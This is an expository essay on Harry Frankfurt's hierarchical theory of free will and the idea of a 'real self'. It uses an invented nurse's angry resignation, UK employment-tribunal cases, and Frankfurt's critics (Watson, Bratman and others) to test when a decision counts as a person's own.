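# Frankfurt's hierarchical account of free will and the idea of a calm, considered real self

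## When a decision is said not to be a person's own

Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, held that human beings differ from other animals in caring which of their own desires move them to act. Philosophers call his account hierarchical because it places desires about desires on a level above desires to do things. Frankfurt set it out in 1971 in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which Gary Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982) with an essay of his own that takes a different view. The account belongs to a family of views on which only part of a person's psychology, the "real self", represents the person. Everyday talk often relies on a simpler version, in which the real self is the calm one that thinks things over and plans ahead, and a decision made in rage or panic does not fully count as the person's own. This version differs from Frankfurt's account, though people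 easily confuse the two, and the difference matters whenever someone wants to undo a decision or overrule someone else's.

In an invented case, a nurse is finishing a sixteen-hour double shift on a ward that is two people short when the ward manager asks why a chart is late. The nurse shouts that she is resigning immediately, drops her badge on the desk and drives home. After sleeping, she phones the ward at seven the next morning and asks for her job back. She says, "That wasn't me," and her sister, who has known her all her life, agrees that it wasn't really her.

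The same thing can happen in public. Suppose a bomb goes off in a capital city, and two nights later the national assembly passes a law that lets the police detain suspects without charge. Four months later, a few members still think it is a good law and a few have opposed it from the start, but most regret it and would not vote for it again. Some of them tell reporters that the country was not itself that week.

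### Three questions in one phrase

Someone who says "it wasn't really her" may be answering any of three questions, and the answers can differ. The first is about attribution, whether the act expresses who she is or merely came from her. The second is about responsibility, whether anyone may blame or praise her for it. The third is about authority, whether other people should treat the decision as settled.

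The obvious reply to the nurse is that she was the one shouting. Hugh Collins, writing about angry resignations on the UK Labour Law Blog (2024), corrects the common view that people under pressure say things they do not really mean. He says they do mean them "at that moment of intense heat", though the words exaggerate the feeling. That leaves open whether the nurse's outburst expressed a lasting attitude, because her fury fits two explanations equally well. She may have resented the staffing on that ward for a year and been too polite to mention it until she was exhausted. Or she may love the job, and the outburst may have been little more than exhaustion.

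The responsibility at issue here is moral. A branch that falls on a car is causally responsible for the broken window, but it makes no sense to blame the branch (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Free Will*). In *Freedom and Resentment*, Peter Strawson (1963) sorted the pleas people make to head off resentment. Someone who pleads "he didn't mean to" or "he was pushed" invites the injured party to see the injury differently while still regarding the other person as an ordinary responsible adult. Someone who pleads "he wasn't himself", or that he has been under great strain recently, invites a different view of the person. Strawson thought the phrase "he wasn't himself" was "logically comic" but took it seriously. People normally deal with one another under normal stresses, so they feel less resentment, though perhaps still some, towards a man who behaves badly under abnormal ones.

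Strawson also observed that to ask for forgiveness is partly to admit that the attitude one showed was fit to be resented, and partly to disown it for the future. On the phone, the nurse will probably say both "I'm sorry" and "that wasn't me". These are in some tension, because by apologizing she concedes that the shouting was hers. The manager may accept the apology, bear her no grudge, and still not give her the job back.

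That last decision is about authority, and the manager has to make it soon because the rota has a gap. British judges have often dealt with this problem. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *R Omar v Epping Forest District Citizens Advice* (2023) concerned a supervisor at an advice centre who was helping to care for his mother, who had dementia. By his employer's account, he resigned in anger three times in just over a fortnight. The first two times, his line manager told him to calm down and would not accept his resignation, but she accepted the third. Four days later he wrote to retract it, saying he had resigned in the "heat of the moment", and the employer refused.

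Judge Stout, who heard the appeal, drew the rule from decades of similar cases. An employee who has given notice cannot withdraw it without the employer's agreement. But the words count as notice only if a reasonable bystander in the employer's position would have thought, at the time, that the speaker "really intended" to resign and was in his right mind. The decision need not be sensible. What the employee does afterwards matters only as evidence of the situation when he spoke, so a man who meant to resign and then changed his mind has still resigned. Judge Stout conceded that the line between not really intending to resign and changing one's mind is likely to be very fine. She sent the case back for a fresh hearing because the first tribunal had not established what the supervisor said. In a later Employment Tribunal case, *Tony Nixon v Burslem Snooker Hall Ltd*, the judge called *Omar*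 the leading authority on ambiguous resignations and dismissals.

Very little of this depends on what the supervisor was thinking. He agreed that he intended to resign in the moment, but Judge Stout held that this did not settle the case, because an intention that a speaker keeps to himself is irrelevant. In a starker, older case that the Employment Appeal Tribunal reviewed, a Glasgow parks worker with a mental impairment quarrelled with his manager and demanded "his books", meaning that he quit. He turned up for work on the Monday. The appeal judges in 1983 accepted that he may well have meant it when he said it. They asked instead whether the council was entitled to treat his words as a conscious, rational decision, and he won.

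If the nurse had been just as exhausted and furious but had resigned in a flat, courteous voice, a bystander would have noticed nothing, and her resignation would very likely have stood. So a manager can know whether to treat a resignation as settled without knowing whether it expressed the person who gave it. Lawyers also distinguish authority from responsibility. Collins explains on the UK Labour Law Blog that the common law of contract concerns whether either side still has to perform, while the statute on unfair dismissal concerns who should be held responsible for the job ending.

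The three questions differ even more in the assembly's case. Asking whether the vote expressed the assembly is hard without some idea of what it would mean for an assembly, as opposed to its members, to stand for anything. The question of blame is easier, because voters can hold each member responsible for that member's own vote. The excuse "we were all frightened" may lessen the blame without removing it. The law has also been treated as authoritative, with police officers arresting people under it for four months. Members who regret the law can repeal it without needing a theory of the self to justify the repeal, which in Judge Stout's terms is a change of mind. A member who claims that the law never fully counted as the assembly's own decision is making the nurse's claim on behalf of the whole chamber, including members who disagree.

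### Determinism and compatibilism

Philosophers have mostly approached the question of when an action is a person's own through a different worry, about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests imagining a complete description of the universe a hundred million years ago, together with every law of nature. If determinism is true, everything since then follows from these, including the nurse's outburst, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) separates two reasons for alarm. If the thesis holds, nobody could ever have done anything other than what she did, and nobody is the ultimate source of what she does, since the conditions that guaranteed it were in place before her birth. These worries are serious, but neither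 helps the nurse, because determinism would apply equally to a calm resignation, a furious one, and her phone call the next morning. Watson says bluntly that the difference between free and unfree actions, as people normally draw it, has nothing to do with whether determinism is true.

Compatibilism is the view that people could have free will even if determinism were true. Its older defenders, among them Thomas Hobbes and David Hume, relied on an undemanding idea of freedom, on which a person is free when she does what she wants and no outside obstacle stops her. A. J. Ayer, in an essay that Watson reprints, argued that even if every action has a cause, only causes that constrain a person take away her freedom, such as a man with a pistol giving orders. Ayer also counted some inner conditions as constraints. A kleptomaniac is not free in stealing, because he would steal no matter what he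 resolved to do. Ayer held that a person acts freely if she is not constrained in these ways and would have acted differently if she had so chosen.

### Why "she did what she wanted" is not enough

By that formula, the nurse resigned freely. She wanted to leave, said so, and left. Nobody forced her, and she would have stayed if she had chosen to. The same is true of a colleague on her ward who has been thinking since the spring about moving nearer to her parents, finds a post there, and resigns. The formula doesn't distinguish the two resignations because it only compares what a person does with what she wants to do, and for both women these match. Any difference between the resignations must therefore lie in the wanting itself.

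Watson traces the trouble to a confusion of free action with intentional action. Someone who does a thing on purpose was evidently able to do it, so if freedom is just the ability to do what one wants, everything people do on purpose is free. Yet people still question whether an addict or someone in the grip of a phobia acts freely, even though that person may know what they are doing.

A person may be unable to do something even though she would have done it if she had wanted to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case of Danielle, who for psychological reasons is incapable of wanting to touch a blond-haired dog. Her father, unaware of this, offers her a choice of two puppies, one blond and one black, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she could not have done so, because she could not have wanted to.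 After sixteen hours on the ward, the nurse may or may not have been in a milder version of Danielle's condition. Either way, she would have stayed if she had wanted to, so that fact does not show whether she was able to want to stay.

The nurse isn't like Ayer's kleptomaniac either. Nothing compelled her to leave, and a kind word or a chair might have kept her on the ward. It's also not clear that she acted against her own judgement. Watson points out that some desires affect a person's judgement for as long as they last, so that what she wants also seems to her the right thing to do. Late that night, walking out may have seemed the only self-respecting course, and she may have had no second thoughts until she had slept.

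In 1969, Frankfurt had already attacked an assumption behind the older debate, that a person is responsible only if she could have done otherwise. In his example, Jones has resolved to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, and secretly stands ready to make Jones shoot if Jones shows any sign of wavering. Jones never wavers, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems as much to blame as he would have been without Black, because he acted for his own reasons. Philosophers still argue about whether the example works. If it does, blame depends on how the act actually came about, and it makes sense to look at what was going on in the person rather than at the options open to her.

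In his 1971 paper, Frankfurt noted that nobody supposes an animal has free will just because it is free to run in whatever direction it wants. So he asked whether the desire that moves a person to act is one that she wants to move her. He thought his answer was neutral about determinism. He also held that a person may be morally responsible for what she did even if her will was not free when she did it.

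Frankfurt would ask whether the nurse, as she dropped the badge on the desk, wanted her anger to be what moved her. Quite possibly she did. His question does not concern how tired she was or how she would feel at seven the next morning. "Higher-order", "calm", "lasting" and "deliberated" are four different descriptions of the real self, and a desire can fit one of them and not the rest. If the nurse stood wholeheartedly behind her anger for the ten minutes that it lasted, her desire would fit only the first.

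## Frankfurt's account: wanting to be moved by a desire

Frankfurt's 1971 account of free will grew out of a disagreement about the word "person". Peter Strawson and A. J. Ayer had defined a person, roughly, as a thing that has both a body and states of consciousness. By that definition a dog is a person. Frankfurt thought this misused the word, because people who ask what a person is generally want to know what matters most, and what is most troubling, about being one. He allowed that members of some other species could be persons and that some human beings might not be. He thought persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their wills, and he based his account of freedom on that difference.

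### Desires about desires

Frankfurt calls a desire to do something, or not to do it, a first-order desire. Dogs and two-year-olds have desires of this kind. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. *Frankfurt's compatibilist theory of free will*, a set of lecture notes (Speaks 2009), gives the example of wanting to eat a bag of potato chips, which is a first-order desire, and wanting to want celery instead, which is a second-order one. Frankfurt granted that some animals even seem to deliberate before they act, but he believed that only human beings form second-order desires, because only they seem able to step back and evaluate what they want.

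Frankfurt used the word "want" very loosely. A person can want something without feeling anything, without knowing that she wants it, or while sincerely believing that she doesn't. She can also want the opposite at the same time. The same is true of second-order desires, so what the nurse says at seven in the morning about what she wanted the night before is good but not conclusive evidence.

Most first-order desires don't lead to action. On an ordinary shift the nurse wants to sit down, to eat and to be somewhere else, but she carries on with the drug round. Frankfurt used the word "will" only for the desire that moves a person to act, or would move her if she acted. A will in this sense differs from an intention, because someone may firmly intend to do one thing and then do another when a rival desire is stronger. Even if the nurse had promised herself at the start of the shift to keep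 her temper, her will as she dropped the badge was the desire to leave.

### The physician who wants a craving

Suppose a physician who treats narcotics addicts thinks he would help them more if he knew what it is like to crave the drug. He comes to want a real craving, with some actual pull towards taking the drug, and not just the sensations that addicts report. But he has no wish to take it, and he may sensibly make sure that he couldn't get any if the craving came.

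At this point he does not desire the drug at all. If a colleague injected him with it, that need not satisfy any desire of his. So a person can want to have a desire without having it, and without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt thought this truncated kind of wanting bordered on contrived, and he made little further use of it. He was interested in the much more common case in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. He called this kind of desire a second-order volition.

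A second-order volition also differs from the physician's wish in that nobody can have one without already having the first-order desire it concerns. In Frankfurt's example, a man wants the desire to concentrate on his work to be what moves him. If that desire moved him to act, he would be concentrating on his work, so he could not coherently want it to move him to act if he had no wish to concentrate. The physician can wish for a craving without already having it only because he wants it to stop short of action.

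In a footnote, Frankfurt admitted a possible exception. A man might admire someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever desire moves that person, without knowing what it is. He may well not have that desire himself. Frankfurt set the case aside as non-standard because the admirer identifies the desire by whose it is rather than by what it is a desire to do.

The nurse can therefore claim that she wanted her attachment to the ward to prevail even while she was shouting only if she already had at least a slight desire to stay. If she had no such desire that night, she had no volition in favor of staying for her anger to defeat, and the wish to stay that she has in the morning is new.

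### Persons and wantons

For Frankfurt, having second-order volitions is what makes someone a person. He called a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton doesn't care which of its desires moves it. Frankfurt's use of the word doesn't imply the recklessness or vice it suggests in ordinary English. He counted as wantons all non-human animals that have desires, all very young children and perhaps some adults. Other adults sometimes act wantonly, when they act on desires about which they have no second-order volition.

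The boundary between persons and wantons is partly a matter of definition. A creature might have only idle second-order desires, like the physician's, and no second-order volitions. Frankfurt called such a creature a wanton, but conceded that this was somewhat arbitrary and that for some purposes it would be better to call it a person.

Frankfurt makes clear that a wanton need not be impulsive. Such a person may reason extremely well, put off acting, and compare ways of getting what he wants. He could calmly plan his purchases a year ahead and still be a wanton, because he never considers whether he wants to be moved by the desires he acts on. Frankfurt writes that "the essence of being a person lies not in reason but in will". Reason is still a precondition, because a creature without it could never become critically aware of its own will.

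### Three addicts

Frankfurt compared three drug addicts to show what second-order volitions add. He stipulated that their addictions have the same physiological basis and that none of them can resist his craving, so any difference between them must lie in each man's attitude towards it.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it, but always fails. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. Both desires are literally his, so whichever he acts on, he does something he wants to do. But he also has a second-order volition: he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. By forming this volition, he identifies himself with the desire to refrain, makes it "more truly his own", and withdraws from the craving. Frankfurt thought this explained how the addict can meaningfully say that the force making him take the drug is not his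 own, which is the closest the 1971 paper comes to "That wasn't me".

The wanton addict may feel the same conflict, but he has no preference about which desire moves him to act. Frankfurt would not call him neutral, because that would suggest he finds the two desires equally acceptable, and he has no view of them at all. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If his craving began to fade, he would do what he could to revive it.

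| | Unwilling addict | Wanton addict | Willing addict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order desires | To take the drug; to refrain | To take the drug; perhaps also to refrain | To take the drug |
| Second-order volition | That the desire to refrain be his will | None | That the desire to take the drug be his will |
| Will | The desire to take the drug | The desire to take the drug | The desire to take the drug |
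| Is his will free? | No, and it is not the will he wants | No, by default, since there is no will that he wants | No, since the craving would move him whatever he wanted |
| Does he take the drug of his own free will? | No, he takes it against his will | Neither of his own free will nor against it | Yes |

The last row's description of the wanton's act follows from a remark of Frankfurt's, though he did not state it outright. He said that the desire that moves a person to act is either the will he wants or a will he wants to be without, and that for a wanton it is neither.

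### Three kinds of freedom

The last two rows of the table differ because Frankfurt distinguished three things that people treat as one and call freedom.

Freedom of action is, roughly, the freedom to do what one wants. Freedom of the will is the freedom to have the will one wants, which requires more than happening to have that will. Someone whose will is free could make any of her first-order desires her will, or could make a different one her will instead. A person can have this freedom without freedom of action. Suppose that, unknown to the nurse, a porter has locked the doors of the ward. She cannot leave, but she is exactly as free as before to settle whether her anger or her loyalty moves her. The example requires that she not know about the lock, because knowing might affect what she wanted.

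Whether a person acts of her own free will depends on how her action actually came about. She acts freely when she does what she wants to do because she wants to do it, and the desire that moves her does so because she wants it to. This can be true even if no other desire could have moved her.

The willing addict fits this description although his will is not free. He could not have had a different will, because the craving would have moved him regardless. But Frankfurt was "inclined" to say that the addict's desire for the drug has two sufficient explanations, the addiction and his own wish that the desire should move him. Since the addiction is not the only reason the desire is effective, the addict may be morally responsible for taking the drug. So a person can be responsible without having a free will, but Frankfurt thought the person must still have acted freely, or of his own free will.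 It follows that the unwilling addict is not responsible for taking the drug.

One can doubt whether the willing addict's approval helps to produce his act. The case resembles the one in which Black stands ready to make Jones shoot, except that Black never has to do anything, whereas the addiction is active every time the addict takes the drug. As evidence that the approval matters, Frankfurt points out that the addict would try to restore his addiction if it weakened. This shows that he endorses his craving, but it is less clear whether it shows that his approval contributes to his taking the drug.

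Speaks raises a related doubt about the Black and Jones case. If people can be responsible without free will, then proving that responsibility doesn't require alternatives would not prove that free will doesn't require them. The doubt is correct under Frankfurt's 1971 definitions, because a person whose will is free could, in some sense, have had a different will. Frankfurt called the question of what that sense is a vexed one.

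Other people's responsibility for an act does not necessarily reduce the agent's. Frankfurt imagined that someone had deliberately caused the willing addict's addiction, and he thought that both might then be fully responsible for the drug-taking, though neither would be solely responsible. He compared them to two people who, unaware of each other, flick separate switches at the same instant, when either switch alone would have turned on the light. The managers who left the nurse's ward two people short didn't set out to make her resign, so the parallel is loose. But on Frankfurt's view, if she resigned of her own free will, their blame need not reduce hers.

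Frankfurt thought that any theory of free will should explain why people want a free will and why they don't think animals have one. He thought Roderick Chisholm's rival theory did neither. Chisholm held that a free action begins with an event, presumably in the brain, that the agent causes and no other event causes. Frankfurt objected that a rabbit could do the same whenever it moves its leg, and that the theory gives no reason to care about having such a power. On Frankfurt's own theory, to enjoy a free will is to have certain important desires satisfied, and to lack one is to be a "helpless bystander" to the forces that move one. Speaks counts these explanations among the theory's strengths, and adds that it explains free will in terms of desire, which is not very mysterious.

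*It's Easy Being Free* presents an objection to theories of this kind. Someone whose will conflicts with her second-order volition could, with enough therapy, bring the two into line, either by changing what moves her or by changing what she wants to be moved by. If freedom requires only harmony between the two levels, giving in would make her as free as recovery would. Frankfurt's distinctions answer part of this objection. An unwilling addict who talked himself into loving the drug would become a willing addict, and his will would be no freer than before. But he would now take the drug of his own free will, and could be responsible for it, merely because he had stopped minding. The three definitions do not rule out this result, which is harder to accept.

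### Jeffrey's smoker

In 1974 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey put a similar idea into symbols in *Preference among Preferences*. He used a connective, "Pref", that joins two sentences to make a third (Moutafakis, 1987, *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*). Since "she prefers this to that" is itself a sentence, it can stand on either side of another "Pref".

Jeffrey's example is a heavy smoker. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, describes him as preferring smoking to abstaining, while also preferring "preferring abstaining to smoking" to "preferring smoking to abstaining". If S stands for "he smokes" and N for "he does not smoke", the smoker's position is:

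S Pref N

(N Pref S) Pref (S Pref N)

These are consistent, because the first line compares two things he might do and the second compares two preferences he might have. He would contradict himself only if he held both N Pref S and S Pref N.

The notation also describes the three addicts if S stands for taking the drug and whichever desire wins counts as the preference. All three then satisfy S Pref N. The unwilling addict also satisfies the smoker's second line, and the willing addict satisfies its reverse, (S Pref N) Pref (N Pref S). The wanton has no second line. Giving him one that ranks the two preferences equally would be a mistake, for the same reason that Frankfurt would not call him neutral.

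This notation cannot represent the physician's second-order desire. He prefers not taking the drug, and he wants to keep that preference while feeling some craving for the drug. A ranking shows only which option he prefers, so it omits his wish for a craving that he doesn't act on. Ji, an economist, uses "preferring a preference" to mean preferring to behave as if one held it, and explicitly distinguishes this from a second-order desire, which concerns one's state of mind. For example, a killer who has decided not to kill may still wish that he didn't want to kill. Preferences among preferences are therefore a better model of second-order volitions than of second-order desires in general.

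Ji's own model helps to explain why such preferences are hard to detect. In its simplest form it describes an evaluator who cares only about the act of choosing, not about the outcome, and who values the choice of option x from a menu A as

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

Here v measures how good each option is according to the ranking the evaluator thinks a person should ideally have, and r(A) is an option from the same menu used as a standard of comparison. As long as the menu stays the same, v(r(A)) is constant, so the evaluator ranks choices as v ranks the options. Ji concludes that with a fixed menu, behaviour cannot distinguish a second-order preference from an ordinary first-order one. The nurse chose only once, between staying and leaving, so nobody could tell from that choice alone which desire she wanted to be moved by.

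People also have preferences about other people's preferences. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026) begins with a wife who is upset that the dishes aren't done but hasn't asked her husband to do them, because she thinks he ought to want to. Frankfurt's second-order volitions, by contrast, are always about one's own will. The nurse's sister may strongly prefer that the nurse be moved by loyalty, and may have that in mind when she says that it wasn't really her, but the sister's preference is not the nurse's volition.

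People can also have preferences about their second-order preferences. In a passage from *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, reproduced in the online post *Stanovich on CEV*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich adds this third level to the smoker's case. John smokes and wishes he preferred not to. If he endorses that wish on reflection, he has more reason to join a programme for quitting or to keep out of smoky bars. If he instead finds that he cares more about smoking than about the wish, the wish may weaken. Frankfurt knew that the series has no theoretical limit. He thought that a person ends it by identifying decisively with one of her desires, though critics have asked what gives that identification its authority.

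### What a second-order volition need not be

In the smoker's case, the second-order preference happens to be the healthy and prudent one. Stanovich gives a judgement about "long-term lifespan considerations" as an example of what such a preference might rest on. Readers can easily mistake this example for part of the definition and conclude that Frankfurt thinks the real self is the one that plans ahead.

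Frankfurt set almost no conditions on why a person wants one desire and not another to move her. In a footnote he said that the reasons need not be moral, and that a person may even be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming a second-order volition and give no serious thought to what is at stake. Such volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. Watson objected to this because he thought that a person's values make up her standpoint.

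A second-order volition also does not require forethought. Frankfurt warned against generalizing from the unwilling addict, whose long struggle may suggest that people form their volitions by deliberating and then fight to enforce them. Some people are kind when they want to be kind and nasty when they want to be nasty, without planning or self-control. Someone who wants her nastiness to move her, and is then nasty without thinking about it, meets Frankfurt's conditions.

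Frankfurt asked what a person wants when she acts. In the example of the man who wants to concentrate on his work, he asked which desire moves the man "when the chips are down", and whether that is the desire the man wants to have at that time. It is irrelevant how long the man has had the desire or whether he will still have it next week.

Frankfurt did require that the person not be too divided. If someone's second-order desires conflict and she cannot resolve the conflict, she may have no second-order volition. In a severe case she may be unable to act, or her will may operate without her taking part. Being sufficiently undivided is thus a psychological condition on acting as a person, but calm is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting it. Someone may be torn while calm or entirely undivided while furious, since rage often removes reservations that would return once she calmed down.

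Stanovich points out that nothing in Frankfurt's notion of higher-order desires protects a person from higher-order judgements that harm her. A young woman who starves herself may have a second-order volition never to let hunger move her, and may hold to it calmly for years. On Frankfurt's account, she identifies with her desire not to eat. That may be a reason to look for a further test of what is good for her, but it would be a different test from Frankfurt's.

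### The nurse's resignation on two assumptions

Suppose first that the nurse wants her anger to move her. She is sick of keeping quiet about her objections to the staffing. When the manager asks about the chart, she wants to apologize and finish the shift, but she also wants to walk out. She wants the desire to walk out to prevail, and it does. On Frankfurt's account, she then resigns of her own free will. Perhaps, after sixteen hours, she is too exhausted to be moved by any other desire. In that case her will is not free, and she is like the willing addict, but her resignation is still her own. What she tells the manager in the morning would be true if she means only to say what she wants now, but false if she means that the anger was never hers.

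Now suppose that she wanted her attachment to the ward to move her. She is appalled to hear herself shouting. As she pulls off the badge, she wants to stop and wants that desire to overcome her temper, but it doesn't. She is in something like the unwilling addict's position. Both desires are literally hers, but she identifies with the one that failed to move her, so "That wasn't me" is a fair description.

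She is not quite like the unwilling addict, because his craving was irresistible and her anger may not have been. If she could have kept quiet, most people would call her failure weakness and still blame her somewhat. Frankfurt's three addicts do not settle this kind of case, since all their cravings are irresistible. Taken strictly, his view that responsibility requires acting of one's own free will seems to excuse her, which is too generous if it also excuses everyone who has been rude against their own better wishes. Watson admitted a similar gap in his own theory, which does not by itself distinguish weakness of will from compulsion.

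A third possibility is that for those ten minutes she had no second-order volition at all, and acted wantonly. This would be difficult to establish, because Frankfurt allowed that a person can form such a volition without thinking and be unaware of having it. She may have had one even though she didn't stop to consider the matter.

On the first two assumptions, the nurse is equally tired, shouts equally loudly, and makes the same phone call after the same night's sleep. The only difference is what she wanted to be moved by, and that alone decides whether the resignation was hers. The same test applies to her colleague, who resigned politely after months of thought to live nearer her parents. Perhaps she was moved by a sense of daughterly duty that she has resented since she was a girl and has always wished had less power over her. If so, she resigned against her second-order volition, and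 on Frankfurt's account her resignation was less her own than a furious resignation that the nurse fully backed.

By morning the nurse has a new second-order volition, to be moved by her affection for the job. She is rested when she forms it, and it may last for years. But she may also have had a second-order volition the night before, and Frankfurt gave no reason in 1971 why the later one should overrule the earlier one.

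## Why a higher-order desire should speak for the person

The nurse may have had two second-order volitions about the same resignation, one that night and another the next morning. Before anyone can say which should prevail, they must explain why either counts as hers in a way that her temper does not. Gary Watson raised this objection to Frankfurt's account in *Free Agency* (1975), and Frankfurt kept returning to it in his later work.

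### Watson's objection

Watson wanted the same thing as Frankfurt, an account of why some desires are more truly a person's own than others. He thought that ranking desires by order could not supply it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A second-order volition is itself a desire.
2. Adding a desire to a conflict adds a contender. It does not give any of the contenders a special place.
3. A person may not care which of her second-order desires wins, just as a wanton does not care which first-order desire wins. The same can happen at every higher level.
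4. So a desire does not become a person's own merely because she has a higher-order desire in its favour.

Frankfurt defined a volition as a kind of desire, which causes a problem in the nurse's case. Suppose she wants to walk out, also wants to stay, and wants the desire to stay to win. That last desire was supposed to show which side she is on, but on Watson's view it only adds a second desire to the side of staying. If she walks out anyway, one strong desire has beaten two weaker ones, and it is unclear why this should count as a defeat for her and not just for those two desires.

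People can have a desire and think little of it. They can therefore be indifferent even to a higher-order desire, although wanting a desire to prevail looks like a way of caring whether it does. Watson gives the example of someone who was brought up to believe that divorce is always to be avoided, and who still recoils from it although he no longer sees any reason to stay married. A wish not to be moved by anger could survive from childhood in the same way. If the nurse has such a wish but regards it as something her mother drilled into her, the wish is no more her own than her anger is, even though it is of a higher order.

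She could try to settle the matter with a third-order desire, but the same doubt arises about that desire, and so on without end. *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* (2000), a defence of Frankfurt, treats this regress separately from the problem of authority, because stopping the series does not explain why the last desire has authority over the others. Frankfurt joked that "a saving fatigue" might keep people from forming ever higher-order desires. Fatigue would no doubt stop the series, but it would not give the last desire authority.

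Watson also thought that Frankfurt had the order of explanation backwards. People deciding what to do usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires should move them. If the nurse concludes that she ought to stay, her reasons for staying are also reasons for wanting the desire to stay to prevail. On this view, her second-order volition follows from her judgement about what to do and has no independent authority.

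### Deciding that no question remains

Frankfurt anticipated the regress. In 1971 he wrote that when a person identifies decisively with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. For example, a man may want, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. If someone asks whether he also wants to have that second-order desire, he can properly insist that the question does not arise. He has decided that nothing further remains to be asked, which is different from being indifferent to the question. Frankfurt thought it mattered little whether we describe this as an endless series of confirming desires or as the point at which asking about higher orders becomes pointless.

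Watson called Frankfurt's reply lame if "decisive" means only that the person refuses to go any higher, because the stopping place is then arbitrary. If it means more, Frankfurt has in Watson's view admitted that the commitment, not the ranking of desires, determines which desire speaks for the person, and a person can commit herself to a course of action without forming any desire about her desires. Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, objects that nobody can simply decide whether a question remains. If someone has not thought a matter through, a discerning observer will still find questions to ask about it, however firmly she has made up her mind.

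Piper's point seems right about whether a desire is worth having. It's less clearly right about where a person stands, because deciding is one way people come to stand somewhere. But even if we grant this, decisiveness is little help with the nurse, because she was decisive both when she dropped her badge on the desk and again on the telephone.

### Checking a sum

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt conceded that being of a higher order is not enough to give a desire authority. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, reconstructs his reply, which starts from two ways a person can be divided. A first-order desire may override her second-order volition, as happens to the unwilling addict. Or her higher-order desires may conflict with one another, in which case she has no settled view for a craving or her temper to override. A person without this second kind of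 conflict is wholehearted.

To show that such a person need not stop arbitrarily, Frankfurt compared her to someone doing arithmetic who has checked his answer and could go on checking indefinitely. At some point he accepts the answer without reservation, because he believes that no further accurate inquiry would require him to change his mind and so has no reason to continue. Frankfurt thought that people commit themselves to desires in the same way, through a decision that makes a desire fully their own and no longer something that merely occurs in them, like a spasm. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare interpret the comparison a little more loosely. In their version, the person only has to decide that further checking is not warranted, and she need not judge that no conflict will ever turn up.

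In arithmetic, a column of figures has a total whether or not anyone adds it up, and checking is a way to find it. When a person asks whether a desire is hers, the counterpart of that total might be the worth of the thing she wants. But in that case, as Watson had said, her judgement of worth matters rather than the order of her desires. The counterpart might instead be a fact about whether she is in conflict. Frankfurt seems to have meant this, since he thought it reasonable to stop questioning a desire once conflict and doubt have ended.

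Frankfurt defined a decisive commitment by what the person believes when she makes it, and that belief may be false. If the nurse had no reservations at night and was sure she never would have any, her commitment was decisive, even though it did not last until morning. This conflicts with a third answer, that the total is whatever she would conclude if she kept checking for long enough in good conditions. On that answer, her volition at seven in the morning would correct the one she had the night before.

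Treating identification as a decision raised a problem, which Rostbøll credits to the philosopher Michael Bratman: people do not identify with some of the decisions they make. *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* adds that although deciding is always something a person does, her decision may rest on self-deception or have no effect on how she acts. For example, the nurse may decide on the drive home to be someone who never loses her temper, but still lose it later that week.

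### Having no interest in change

By 1992, in *The Faintest Passion*, Frankfurt had given up the idea that identification is a kind of decision. He now held that a higher-order desire is a person's own if she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no interest in making changes. She does not have to approve of her condition, choose to leave it alone, or feel anything about it. She may even know that it could be better with no net loss and not care. Because satisfaction is not a further attitude, there is no further attitude that might or might not be hers.

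Frankfurt's appeal to satisfaction does stop the regress. Peeters agrees in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, but argues that it fails to give sufficient grounds for being a person. Rostbøll explains why someone might think so. A wanton does not care about its will, and Frankfurt's satisfied person need not think, accept or do anything about hers. To distinguish the two, Frankfurt added that her lack of interest in change must come from her understanding and evaluation of how things are with her. Rostbøll thinks Frankfurt cannot both require this evaluation and say that she need not do anything. If she takes no stance on her condition, satisfaction is only something that happens to her, but if she has to evaluate it, she does take a stance, and Watson can ask what makes that stance hers.

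Frankfurt could reply that a person might evaluate her desires and be satisfied with them without forming a further desire to keep them. Similarly, a woman who looks round her kitchen and leaves everything where it is has evaluated the kitchen, but she need not have formed a separate desire that it stay the same. Her lack of interest in moving the table results from that evaluation. But this reply depends heavily on the person's evaluation of her desires, and Frankfurt's definition sets no standard for how well she must evaluate them.

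Bratman had a further worry that applies directly to the nurse. Someone may have no interest in changing anything because she is exhausted or depressed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an addict who has given up the struggle and drearily resigned herself to the drug. She is willing in a sense, since she sees no point in resisting, but she doesn't seem to identify with her craving. Fischer and Ravizza, in *Reply to Comments*, share Frankfurt's intuition that an addict who gives in because he knows resistance is futile is passive, and is not responsible for taking the drug if he was not responsible for becoming addicted. They call the missing quality "self-engagement" and admit that it is hard to define. In 1994 Frankfurt amended his view again to require that identification be active, so it was no longer enough for a desire to go unopposed.

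After sixteen hours on the ward, the nurse may have let her anger continue because opposing it would have taken effort. If so, her lack of reservations that night is poor evidence that she stood behind it. This is not a general reason to prefer the rested self to the tired one. A tired person may put everything she has left into her anger, and Bratman's worry then casts no doubt on it. The worry does apply to a depressed person who is calm for months and thinks about her job every day, but stays only because nothing seems worth changing.

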